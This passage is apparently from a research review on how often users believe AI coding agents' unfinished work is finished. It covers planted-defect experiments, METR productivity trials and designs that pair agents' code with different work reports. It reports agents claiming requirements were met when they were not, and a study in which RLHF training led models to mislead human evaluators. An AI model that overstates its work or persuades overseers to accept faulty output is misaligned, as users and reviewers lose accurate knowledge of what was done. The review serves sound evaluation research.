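In the debriefing, researchers should identify every planted fault, explain that many people miss such faults, and let participants withdraw their data. If participants worked in their own projects, the researchers also have to remove the faults before anyone merges or deploys the code.

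### "Looks Fine to Me"

Dissanayake and colleagues published the most detailed experiment of this kind in October 2026. Their 36 participants were aged 19 to 35 and knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions. They could reread the requirements, edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. Each function had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it off. The instructions said these checks covered only basic functionality.

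The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had a defect that the checks missed, and in the other two it failed the checks and included a comment pointing to the problem. Participants did one task of each type, saw their results, and then did another of each. The researchers varied the order of the tasks between participants.

Of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable outcome, participants left 43 unresolved. In 34 of those 43 (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

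The 79% excludes participants who found a fault and fixed it, because they handed off finished work, so it is not the false-belief rate for the agent's work. Of the 71 functions that the agent had left faulty, participants handed off 61% unrepaired, and 48% unrepaired with high confidence. The false-belief rate, F, is therefore roughly 48% to 61%, depending on how many participants with middling confidence thought the work was finished. Allowing for sampling error, the true share of functions handed off unrepaired could be anywhere from about 49% to 71%, and the range could be wider because each person contributed two tasks.

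Results also varied greatly between the six defects:

| What the function does | Silent defect | Found and fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Lists who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Reports each machine's status | Keeps the first reading listed instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
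| Orders a waiting list | Keeps a member's first request listed instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merges duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Totals members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to which functions still had faults. In the first round, it averaged 4.30 when they had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had not. A team that rechecked only work rated 3 or lower would have caught 9 of the 43 faulty functions.

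Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. The longer time includes fixing the defect and testing the repair, so the difference doesn't show that participants would have found the missed defects with five more minutes of checking.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher for the one they caught. People who generally gave themselves high ratings were not more thorough than others, so the ratings are useful mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person.

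### Where the checking failed

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond the required checks, such as running an example or questioning the agent. But in 23 tasks, their checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" the code. In another 5, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect.

In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. In 5 of these, they had the wrong output in front of them but did not recognise what it meant. They recognised the defect in the other 30 and fixed it in 26. They resolved two more defects without a targeted test, bringing the total resolved to 28.

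Researchers need to record what each test could have revealed, because a count of tests run or questions asked would be a poor measure of whether a user was likely to find the fault.

### Feedback, skill and visible failures

Participants resolved many more silent defects in the second round, after seeing their first results. They were no more likely to check beyond what was required (about 92% of tasks in the first round and 91% in the second), but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. Their tests seemed better targeted, although that difference could be due to chance. Average confidence fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09. Learning that they had missed defects may have made participants check better without noticeably lowering their confidence in the work they handed off.

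More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Experience with coding agents made no detectable difference.

The researchers also expected a visible failure to put participants on their guard, but overall, participants resolved about the same share of silent defects before the failure (39%) as after it (40%). They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the defect came immediately after the failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

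Suspicion may fade after a single success, but only six people had a correct task in between. The paper's two breakdowns also differ by one resolved defect. One gives 40% of 35, which is 14, while the counts in the other, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the missing defect belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles. The researchers call the result suggestive.

### What limits the result

Two-thirds of the agent's outputs were faulty, which would be unusual for anyone who uses a good coding agent every day. Participants knew this after the first round, and one who said there "might be a trap in the questions" checked more thoroughly from then on. In the first round, before anyone had seen results, participants failed to resolve 26 of 36 silent defects (72%). That rate may be closer to the rate for unsuspecting users, though participants already knew that researchers were recording their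 gaze and pulse.

Other features of the study tend to have the opposite effect, making participants less likely to catch defects than people working on their own projects. Nobody depended on the code, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. The functions were also unfamiliar to participants, whereas the owner of an invoicing website knows which customers have hundreds of invoices. However, a single function is much easier to inspect than a change spread across a large project.

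The paper also gives no confidence ratings for the correct outputs, so readers can't tell whether participants were more confident in correct code than in faulty code, or calculate the sensitivity and bias described in the previous section.

### Judging assertions

Kaufman and colleagues showed 86 programmers short checks known as assertions, half of them correct and half incorrect. The incorrect ones were real mistakes by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though the researchers discarded any that were trivial or very long. Each programmer judged ten items in an online survey. They recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

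The hardest faults to notice looked almost exactly like correct code. One function returned the elements common to two lists. Of the programmers who saw the correct assertion for it, 92% recognised it as correct. Only 10% of those who saw the incorrect assertion noticed the fault, which appeared only if the first list contained duplicates.

Programmers took an average of 123 seconds when they correctly rejected an assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. Because they had nothing to repair, the extra time supports the idea that finding faults takes longer, which the times in "Looks Fine to Me" could not establish. Unlike in that study, programming experience did not predict accuracy. Experience may help more when people can run their own tests, or the other experiment may have differed because it had few beginners and experts.

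Some assertions came with a comment describing what they checked. Comments did not improve accuracy overall, even when they were exact. Comments that left out one of the conditions were associated with higher confidence than no comment (4.25 against 3.99) and with lower accuracy than exact comments. An incomplete work report could affect users in a similar way, but a one-line comment differs greatly from a report on an hour's work.

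### A clearer display

Better displays might help users find more faults. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this at Microsoft Research in three studies of 12 people each. They used a computer-use agent, which operates a web browser to answer questions, so the results may not carry over to coding.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three formats for summarizing the agent's work. They recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each format came with different questions, so some of the difference may be because some questions were harder. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

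For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the agent's full log, linking each requirement to the relevant step. Twelve new participants used both this display and the original one. Half of the answers they judged were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
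| Average confidence when they missed an error (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when they accepted a correct answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Participants found errors faster with the new display but did not find more of them. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so F is 46% for both. Accuracy rose only because participants doubted two correct answers with the original display and none with the new one.

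The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, participants were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the correct ones, so their doubt was some indication that an answer was wrong. With the new display, that difference disappeared. The agent sometimes wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, and the new display then showed a green check mark beside it, which may have reassured participants.

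These averages are imprecise because each display had only 11 missed errors. The 95% interval for the increase in confidence runs from almost nothing to a very large effect, and the interval for the time saved includes zero. The study is therefore weak evidence that clearer displays generally make users overconfident, but it is a good reason to measure confidence whenever someone tests a new display.

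### Evidence that users know their limits

*(Im)Paired Programming* gives a more favorable view of users' judgment. Balepur and colleagues asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game. Half worked with an agent that edited their code, and the other half used a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write the code themselves. The students then rated how well they understood their code and answered questions about it without looking back at the full program.

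Students who used the agent completed more of the game but understood it less, answering about 67% of the questions correctly, compared with 84% in the other group. They seemed to know this, since they also rated their own understanding lower. Across all 54 students, those who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, and the ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in scores. Students could also predict how well they would extend the program without the agent, though less accurately.

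This is evidence that users have some insight into their own knowledge. The thoroughness ratings in "Looks Fine to Me" also support this, as does the lower confidence in wrong answers with Microsoft's original display.

However, a correlation doesn't show that users are calibrated, meaning that they are right as often as they expect. Three students who expect to score 70%, 80% and 90% but score 40%, 50% and 60% are each 30 percentage points too optimistic, even though their expectations correlate perfectly with their scores. The researchers converted ratings from 1 to 5 into numbers between 0 and 1, so a 4 became 0.75. But a student who chose 4 was not predicting a score of 75%, so the results can't show whether students were overconfident.

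The correlation also pools the two groups. Students with the agent had lower ratings and lower scores, which would produce some correlation even if nobody in either group could judge their own understanding. The correlation among agent users alone would be more relevant.

Understanding code is also different from knowing whether it is finished. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use the agent Cline to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. The engineers paid close attention while planning, less while the agent worked, and little to the final code. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain the first one. But they had checked the resulting spreadsheet and it was correct, so accepting the result was reasonable. The script had no planted fault, so the study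 didn't test whether they would have noticed one.

Balepur and colleagues also collected more direct data on completion. After building the game, students ticked the requirements they thought they had met, and the researchers scored each game against a 15-point rubric. Comparing the ticks with the rubric scores would show how often students believed they had met a requirement when they had not.

### Why the everyday rate remains unknown

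In all three experiments with known faults, people accepted roughly half of the faulty work:

| Study | What people judged | Share that was faulty | Faulty work accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Functions by a coding agent | Two-thirds, half of it silently | 61% of silent defects left unrepaired |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Assertions by a language model | Half | 51% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Answers by a web-browsing agent | Half | 46% with either display |

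This is good evidence that F can be high even when people have the requirements in front of them and time to check. The similarity of the three figures means little, though, because researchers avoid planting faults that everyone would find or that nobody could, which tends to produce results in the middle.

Everyday F depends on the mixture of faults that agents actually leave. If s is the share of unfinished tasks whose defects are silent, then:

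F = s × (F for silent defects) + (1 − s) × (F for visible failures)

If users always notice visible failures, the second term is zero. With the 61% miss rate from "Looks Fine to Me", F would then be 18% if three in ten unfinished tasks had silent defects, and 55% if nine in ten did. The type of silent defect matters just as much. Participants missed the ignored refunds in 25% of cases and the merged classes in 92%. F would be about 8% if three in ten unfinished tasks had silent defects and all were like the ignored refunds, and about 83% if nine in ten had them and all were like the merged classes.

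Nobody has measured that mixture for current agents and ordinary users. Even if someone had, F would also depend on how often users expect faults, how serious a mistake would be for them and how well they know the product. Planted defects are better suited to comparisons, such as whether users miss more faults with one display than with another, because the faults can stay the same while one condition changes. In the same way, an experiment that varies only the work report can measure how much of F the report causes.

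## What users' estimates of time saved can and cannot show

Writers who argue that users overrate coding agents often cite a 2025 trial by METR. Experienced developers in that trial thought AI tools had saved them time, but their records showed that tasks had taken longer with the tools. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes the result as a 43-point calibration error. The trial found a real error in developers' estimates of time, but it did not ask them whether they believed unfinished work was finished. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the study, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that it "only speaks to time savings" and does not fully explain why developers' perceptions differed from reality.

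### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose the tasks on which AI was allowed. Because the tasks were fixed before this random draw, developers splitting their work into smaller pieces when using AI could not inflate its measured effect on output. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time.

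Developers recorded the time they spent on each task, including any changes that a reviewer asked for. The researchers defined the effect of AI as:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but by chance those tasks were also slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. After the researchers adjusted for this, S was +19%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, their later estimate implies 80 minutes with AI, while the records imply 119.

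The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so it barely excludes zero. The misjudgment is better established than the slowdown, because even a 2% slowdown would be 22 points from what the developers believed. This applies to the developers as a group, not to each one. A participant reports in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that the interval for their own speedup ran from −200% to 40%, which is too wide to show whether their memory of being faster was wrong.

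The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. But they misjudged the effect of AI, and using it for months barely changed their minds.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the tools are almost two years old and the developers knew their projects so well that there was little AI could help with. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards. Becker and colleagues warned that their result did not show that AI slows developers in other settings, or that later models would slow them in the same setting.

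### Why the follow-up could not settle the matter

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, published the results in February 2026:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
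| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the developers and tasks for which AI probably saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more of these developers.

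Hours had also become harder to count. Suppose a developer gives an agent a task, spends 40 minutes on something else while it runs, and then checks the result for 10 minutes. The task took 50 minutes by the clock but only 10 minutes of the developer's attention. A developer who runs several agents at once has to decide how to count the overlapping time, and two developers may decide differently.

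METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than these estimates, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase. The post does not report the average speedup developers believed they had, so it cannot show whether the 2025 gap between perceived and actual speed had narrowed.

Two of the smaller problems concern task completion. Some developers were less likely to complete a task if they had to do it without AI, and one completed none of these tasks. Others said the quality of their work differed depending on whether they used AI, for example in how many tests they wrote. A finished task may therefore have involved different amounts of work with and without AI, and comparing hours cannot correct for that.

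### Asking people how much AI helps

METR has also tried surveys, which are cheaper than trials and do not require anyone to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

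The two answers can differ without anyone being mistaken, because people change what they do when some tasks become cheap. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who divides an eight-hour day between writing documents and making code changes. A document always takes one hour. A code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. If the engineer gives half the day to each, AI raises the day's output from 4 documents and 0.8 changes to 4 documents and 4 changes. There are three reasonable ways to describe the gain:

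- **Old tasks:** the earlier day's work would now take 4.8 hours instead of 8, so the engineer is 1.67 times as fast.
- **New tasks:** the new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, so the engineer is 3 times as fast.
- **Value:** if the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times changes, it has risen by a factor of 2.24.

An engineer who says "three times faster" is right about the new tasks, but a manager should not take this to mean three times as much value. Some survey answers that look overconfident may be accurate answers to a different question from the one the researchers intended. Counts of output can mislead in a similar way. Kwa (2026) notes that eight times as much merged code does not mean eight times as much research.

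METR still has reasons to think some respondents exaggerated. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group, although they may have overcorrected or do different work. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample is also unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

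A larger claim emerged in November. Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR had collected these answers from informal polls for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered them very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into answering and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The gap between the two figures does not show that employees overestimated their productivity sixfold, since a programmer can work much faster while the company waits for experiments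 to finish. By early December METR had not published a new randomised trial of developers' speed, and its home page still featured the one from 2025.

### Estimating savings from transcripts

Researchers can estimate time saved from session transcripts, without asking users. In February 2026, METR published an analysis by Amy Deng of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. Deng divided that by the time the person spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5x to 13x.

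Deng treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain in productivity, because people use agents where they expect them to help, and some of the work would not have been worth doing by hand. In one sample of eight code changes, the staff member would have skipped about half the estimated hours of work without AI. Deng had only 34 human estimates to compare with the model's, which were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones.

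This measure can also count illusory completion as time saved, which inflates the result. The model was instructed to count a request as successful if the user moved on to a new topic without complaint. In the invoicing example, it would credit the agent with all the hours it takes to write a working export. It also processed each transcript separately, so it could not account for a later session in which someone undid the work or tried again.

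Deng asked several staff members how many times faster Claude Code had made them that day, and every answer was lower than the estimate from the transcripts. That doesn't prove their answers were right, since Deng believes the transcript estimates are too high.

### Errors in both directions

In an earlier trial, users appear to have underestimated how much AI had helped them. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022 to write a simple web server and randomly gave 45 of them GitHub Copilot, then a code-completion tool. Those who completed the task took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a 55.8% reduction. Afterwards, the Copilot users estimated that it had made them 35% more productive.

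Users may not have underestimated the time they saved. The interval for the measured reduction runs from 21% to 89%, so a true saving of 35% would also fit the data. The task was also unusually favorable to AI. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, the 55% figure became the most repeated number in the literature it collected, but every study that extended the work to a broader group of programmers found a smaller gain.

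Peng and colleagues also showed a one-minute video about Copilot to the programmers who had worked without it and asked how much it would have helped. Their average answer was also 35%. Because people who had used the tool and people who had only watched a video gave the same estimate, much of that estimate probably comes from what they expected beforehand. The estimates of METR's developers likewise changed little during the 2025 trial, from a forecast of 24% to a later estimate of 20%. A fixed expectation will be too low where AI helps a lot and too high where it doesn't help.

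*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied expectations directly in a preregistered experiment with 1,237 American adults. Some predicted how long 24 tasks would take, and others did the tasks, either alone or with the chatbot GPT-4o. The tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medalists or summarizing an article, each took less than five minutes, and none involved a coding agent.

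On average, people accurately predicted how long the tasks would take without AI. With AI, the tasks took almost a minute longer than predicted, and about as long overall as without it. AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. It also made the work feel easier, lowering average effort ratings by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that people confuse saving effort with saving time. This is plausible but untested, because most of the people who made the predictions didn't do the tasks. The experiment measured what people expect of AI, so it can't show how much time they believe it saved them after they use it.

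Users' estimates may not show who has benefited from a tool, even when most users correctly sense that it saves time. Lobentanzer describes a study of 252 physicians using software that drafts their notes. In the study, 86.5% thought they were spending less time on documentation, but they were no more likely than the others to show a measured reduction.

### Where unfinished work enters the estimate

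A user who says that an agent saved three hours is making two judgments, one about how long the work took and one about how long it would have taken otherwise. If the work is unfinished, there is also a cost that the user does not yet know about. Suppose that:

- B₀ is how long the user thinks the task would have taken without AI, and T₀ is how long it would really have taken.
- B₁ is how long the user thinks they spent with the agent before hand-off, and T₁ is how long they really spent.
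- R is the later repair time that the user did not expect, beyond what work done without AI would also have needed.

The user believes that the agent saved B₀ − B₁, but it really saved T₀ − T₁ − R. Subtracting the second from the first gives the error:

Error = (B₀ − T₀) + (T₁ − B₁) + R

Only R comes from illusory completion. Suppose the owner of the invoicing website thinks the export would have taken five hours by hand and took one hour with the agent, a saving of four hours. In fact, it would have taken four hours by hand, and the owner spent an hour and a half with the agent. Three weeks later, a customer reports missing invoices, and the repair takes two and a half hours. The agent saved no time, so the owner's estimate was wrong by four hours. One hour of that error came from overestimating the manual work, half an hour from losing track of time, and two and a half hours (R) from the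 unfinished export.

The owner may never correct the estimate, because a colleague may do the repair or it may go into the records as a new bug. The effect on average times depends on how common illusory completion is. In the earlier example of 200 tasks, users wrongly believed that 46 tasks, or 23%, were finished. If each of those took four hours to repair, the repairs would add an average of 0.92 hours per task across all 200. That would cancel most of the savings on tasks that take two hours by hand, but would matter little for tasks that take two days.

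The first two terms can produce a large error even if R is zero. In the trials and the experiment, the researchers kept most unfinished work out of the comparison:

| Study | Work included in the time comparison |
|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, 2025 trial | Tasks that developers had completed to their satisfaction, with time for changes requested in review |
| Peng and colleagues | Programs that had passed all 12 visible tests |
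| Yu, Cheng and colleagues | Answers that were correct and showed reasonable effort |

Repairs made after a change was merged can't explain the gap in METR's trial, because time was no longer being recorded. If AI-assisted work needed extra repairs after merging, the true slowdown would be larger than 19%. The recorded time did include repairs requested by reviewers, but these took about as long with AI as without it, and the quality of the submitted work seemed similar. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code, so they seem to have noticed many of the AI's failures before submitting their work.

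The developers recorded their own times after each task, so they had a reasonable idea of T₁ at the time. They probably overestimated how long the tasks would have taken without AI, or forgot some of the recorded hours by the end of the study. In the experiment by Yu, Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, people accurately predicted the time without AI but underestimated the time with it.

Users can also lose time to distraction on work they do finish. The participant who shared their interval recalled that they would look at social media while a prompt ran and stay there long after it had finished, though mostly outside the trial. Someone who remembers only the typing and reading will leave those minutes out of their estimate.

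### Data that would connect the two errors

To find out how much of the error in users' estimates of time saved comes from unfinished work, researchers would need to follow tasks past hand-off. At hand-off, users would report whether the task meets every requirement, how long they spent on it and how long it would have taken without AI. Independent graders would determine whether it was finished. The researchers would then record all repair time for a fixed period, perhaps three months, and link it to the original task, regardless of who did the repair or what the team called it. They would need the same records for comparable tasks done without AI, since those need repairs too.

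With these data, researchers could calculate the average of each term in the equation. They could also compare users' errors in estimating time saved on finished tasks with their errors on tasks they wrongly believed were finished. If users overestimated their savings equally on both, even after the researchers counted time spent on repairs, illusory completion would explain little of the error. A difference would be harder to interpret, because the tasks that agents leave unfinished are often difficult, and users may misjudge time on difficult tasks for other reasons.

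An experiment with planted defects could remove that problem. Researchers would ask for both judgments at hand-off, then have users repair any defects they had missed. Users who missed a defect should estimate roughly the same time saved as users who received the correct version, because they would have seen nothing wrong. The repair time would then show how many hours their estimates had left out.

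## Separating user overconfidence from differences in agent capability

The overestimation gap depends on the agent as well as its users, so it can mislead anyone who compares two agents. Suppose a company's developers give 200 tasks to agent A, which finishes 60% of them, and later give 200 to agent B, which finishes 85%. With both agents, the developers recognize 95% of the finished tasks as finished.

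| | Agent A | Agent B, if F stays the same | Agent B, if F rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion rate (π) | 60% | 85% | 85% |
| Correct-belief rate (H) | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| False-belief rate (F) | 57.5% | 57.5% | 80% |
| Overestimation gap (G) | 20 points | 4.4 points | 7.8 points |
| Unfinished tasks that developers think are finished | 46 of 80 | 17 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

If F stays the same, the developers judge no better than before, and the gap shrinks only because agent B fails less often. If B's reports are more persuasive and raise F to 80%, the developers misjudge a larger share of B's failures than of A's, but the gap is still less than half as large. In both cases, a company that tracked only G would think its developers' judgment had improved.

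Researchers can partly correct for this by calculating both gaps at the same completion rate. At 60%, agent B's gap would be 0.4 × 0.80 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.29, or 29 points, compared with 20 for agent A. This assumes that B's extra failures would be as convincing as its current ones, though they might well be easier to spot.

### Why comparing F is not enough

F depends on what is wrong with an agent's unfinished tasks, though not on how many there are. Suppose developers accept 20% of visible failures, such as crashes, and 95% of silent defects, whichever agent did the work. Agent A leaves 80 tasks unfinished, half with visible failures and half with silent defects. Developers accept 8 of the visible failures and 38 of the silent defects, so F is 46/80, or 57.5%. Agent B leaves 30 tasks unfinished, 24 of them with silent defects. Developers accept about 1 visible failure and 23 silent defects,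 so F is 24/30, or 80%. F is 22.5 points higher for B even though developers are just as likely to spot each kind of fault in its work, and B's reports need not be any more persuasive than A's.

Complex code can have a similar effect. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed code revision. They accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. If users give stronger agents harder tasks, F could rise for this reason too.

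*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is the closest precedent for F differing between models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program the model wrote and could run it on their own test cases. They did not know whether the model wrote it before or after this training. They approved more of the trained model's programs, although these were correct no more often, and they approved a larger share of the incorrect ones.

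A difference in completion rate can't explain that result, because the training did not improve correctness. But the two versions wrote different programs, so the trained model may have left subtler faults, presented them more convincingly, or both.

### Giving both agents the same tasks

The simplest improvement is to give both agents the same tasks with the same written requirements, because differences in task difficulty can distort the comparison. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analyzed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's failed runs tended to be longer than its successful ones, as earlier studies had reported, because hard tasks produced both long runs and failures. When they compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs tended to be longer.

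Researchers can't easily avoid the problem by choosing different tasks that look equally hard. Twelve of the tasks that all 19 agents failed required changing at most ten lines in a single file, and human annotators had estimated that each would take less than an hour.

Each user should see only one agent's work on a given task, because someone who has noticed that invoices are missing from agent A's export will check agent B's for the same problem. Half of the users can get A's export and B's work on another task, while the other half get the reverse.

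This design shows which agent leaves users with more false beliefs on these tasks, which may be all a company choosing between them wants to know. It doesn't show why, because the code, the faults, the reports and often the interface all differ. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), 20 students worked on the same type of task with GitHub Copilot and with the coding agent OpenHands, in random order. They completed more with the agent, in about half the time. But they could choose among several models in Copilot and had only Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands, and none of them had used a coding agent before. If the researchers had also found a difference in false beliefs, any of these factors could have caused it.

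An agent has two components, the language model and the framework that runs it. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents with the same model agreed on far more tasks than agents with the same framework. To show which component affects users, researchers should change only one of them.

### Matching the failures

Researchers can narrow the comparison to failures of the same kind on the same task. If both agents build an invoice export that silently stops at 100 rows, a difference in F between the two exports can't come from one agent having failed more often or left a less visible type of fault. It could still come from how readable the code is or what the agent's report says about it. The people who classify the faults shouldn't know which agent produced them or whether users noticed them.

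Matching leaves few cases to compare. In the example of 200 tasks, agent A leaves 80 unfinished and agent B leaves 30. If their failures are unrelated, both will fail on only about 12 tasks, and on some of those they will leave different faults. Even if B fails only where A does, there can be at most 30 matches. The matched tasks are also ones that both agents fail, so the result may not hold for easier tasks.

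*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) applies this approach to a related question: why maintainers accept some of the performance fixes that coding agents propose and reject others. It compares accepted and rejected fixes by the same agent, then within the same project, and finally in 40 pairs matched on both. Only 74 projects had both accepted and rejected fixes. Thirty of the 40 pairs came from Copilot and Codex and just two from Claude Code, which is too few to compare agents.

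The paper also describes a problem that matching can't remove. Each agent writes its descriptions in its own template, so in ordinary data agent A's faults always appear with agent A's wording. To separate the two, researchers have to pair one agent's faults with another agent's wording.

### Crossing the code with the report

In a crossed experiment, researchers fix the code in advance and randomly choose which report each user reads with it. The finished invoice export and the one that stops at 100 invoices could each come with any of three reports:

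- **Agent A's report** is the short one used earlier: "Done. The export includes all matching invoices, and all tests pass."
- **Agent B's report** makes the same claims at greater length, with a list of edge cases and a check mark beside each.
- **The neutral report** states only what happened: the agent added a button, used the existing invoice function and ran a test on 20 sample invoices, which passed.

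Suppose that these are the shares of users who believe the task is finished:

| Export | Neutral report | Agent A's report | Agent B's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Unfinished | 45% | 57.5% | 75% |

The unfinished export is identical in all three columns, so only the report or chance can explain why F rises from 45% to 57.5% with agent A's report and 75% with agent B's. With agent A's report, users accept both exports more often and their sensitivity (d′) hardly changes, from 1.41 to 1.46, so they have become more willing to call work finished. Agent B's report raises F further without raising H further, and sensitivity falls to 0.97, so users have become worse at telling the two exports apart.

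Researchers can add agent B's own unfinished export to find out how much of the difference between the agents comes from the code. Suppose F is 57.5% when A's code comes with A's report, 63% when B's code comes with A's report, and 80% when B's code comes with B's report. The total difference between the agents is then 22.5 points. Changing the report accounts for 17 of those points if users see B's code and 17.5 if they see A's, which leaves 5.5 or 5 points, respectively, for changing the code. If the two splits differed widely, the effect of the report would depend on the code, and giving only one split would be misleading.

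A fourth report could state that the export stops at 100 invoices. Users who still believed the task was finished would have missed or misread that statement. To estimate F in ordinary use, researchers would then weight the results by how often each agent discloses such limits, because an experiment that showed only reports overstating the agent's work would exaggerate the harm from that agent's reports.

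### When the report does not fit the code

Swapping reports can create combinations that no agent would produce. If agent B's report mentions a file that doesn't exist in agent A's version, users may become suspicious for a reason unrelated to how B normally writes. The experiment is meant to test a different problem, the false statement that all invoices are included.

One solution is to give both agents the same code and log and have each write the closing report, so that the file names and test results match the code and log. Sometimes an agent will notice the limit of 100 and disclose it. Researchers should keep those reports too, because disclosure is part of how the agent reports. They could collect 20 reports from each agent and draw from them at random, so that no one picks the most misleading one. An agent may describe someone else's work differently from its own, though, so researchers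 should compare these reports with ones it wrote after doing the task itself.

Alternatively, researchers can write down the facts and claims that every report must contain and change only the style. This tests the effect of wording more directly, but it removes differences in what the agents' reports mention, which may matter more. With either method, people who don't know the study's purpose should check each pairing for accidental contradictions before any user sees it, because dropping pairings after the results are in would let the researchers discard inconvenient answers.

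### Evidence on wording

No published experiment appears to pair the same code with different work reports from coding agents, though some experiments vary wording in other settings.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one AI explanation each, justifying a moral judgment about a picture and a short text. Some explanations were sound, while others left out a step, contradicted themselves or invented a detail. The researchers chose the tone at random, independently of the error. People said the explanation contained an error 50.4% of the time when the tone was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Their agreement with the AI and their trust in it barely changed.

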